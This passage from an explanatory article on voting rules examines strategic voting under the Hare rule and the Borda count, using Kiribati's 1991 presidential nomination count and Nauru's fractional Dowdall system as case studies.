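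Allied candidates are seldom clones in real elections. This protection did not apply in Alaska's August 2022 election, for example, because more than 15,000 voters ranked the Democrat, Peltola, between the two Republicans. The Hare rule can also give a losing candidate a reason to withdraw. In the 100-voter election, D's supporters prefer B to A, and B would win if D withdrew. Green-Armytage and colleagues note that such incentives are more common under the Hare rule than under the version that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, because removing a loser under that version cannot change the result when a Condorcet winner exists.

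### The Borda count in Kiribati and Nauru

The Pacific state of Kiribati used the Borda count inside its parliament to choose up to four candidates for president, who then faced a national vote. Each member ranked four names, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, gives the count from 1991, when eight people sought nomination:

| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Points |
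|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 78 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 69 |
| Boanareke Boanareke | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 68 |
| Beniamina Tinga | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 63 |
| Teburoro Tito | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 53 |
| Matakite Bamatang | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 32 |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 25 |
| Tewareka Tentoa | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |

The government's main candidate was Teannaki, and a group of independents backed Teiwaki. The two sides had agreed to exchange preferences. They gave their middle places to two weak candidates, Boanareke and Tinga, which kept out Tito, the popular opposition leader, and Tentoa, who led another group. Boanareke and Tinga went home and did not campaign. Together they won less than 10 percent of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

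This was burying on a large scale, and the Borda count made it effective. Boanareke and Tinga received no first choices. On the same ballots, the Hare rule would have eliminated everyone without first choices and left Teannaki, Teiwaki, Tito and Tentoa as the last four. But members might have voted differently under that rule. The alliance also held 28 of the 41 first choices, so it would have had considerable power under many rules.

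Nauru, another Pacific state, has used a variant of the Borda count to elect its parliament since 1971. Voters must rank every candidate. A first choice is worth 1 point, a second choice 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. Reilly traces the system to Desmond Dowdall, then the country's secretary for justice, who wanted a simpler count than the Australian system, which transfers votes.

These weights reduce the gain from burying. With ten candidates, a voter who honestly ranks a favourite first and its rival second gives the favourite a lead of half a point. Moving the rival to last place raises the lead to 0.9 points, which is less than double, while the same move under the ordinary Borda count makes the lead nine times as large. Clones also help less. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, A still beats B by about 73 points to 70 after B′ enters, and B's party would need three clones to win. But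 the weights increase the gain from compromising, because moving a candidate from second place to first doubles that candidate's points.

Reilly found no evidence of damaging strategic voting in Nauru's general elections, but very little evidence that it was absent. He considers manipulation a real danger in small committees but "practically remote" in mass elections, where voters would need far more information and coordination. Nauru is a weak test of the claim about mass elections, because most of its districts had only a few hundred voters and the country had no formal parties to organise them.
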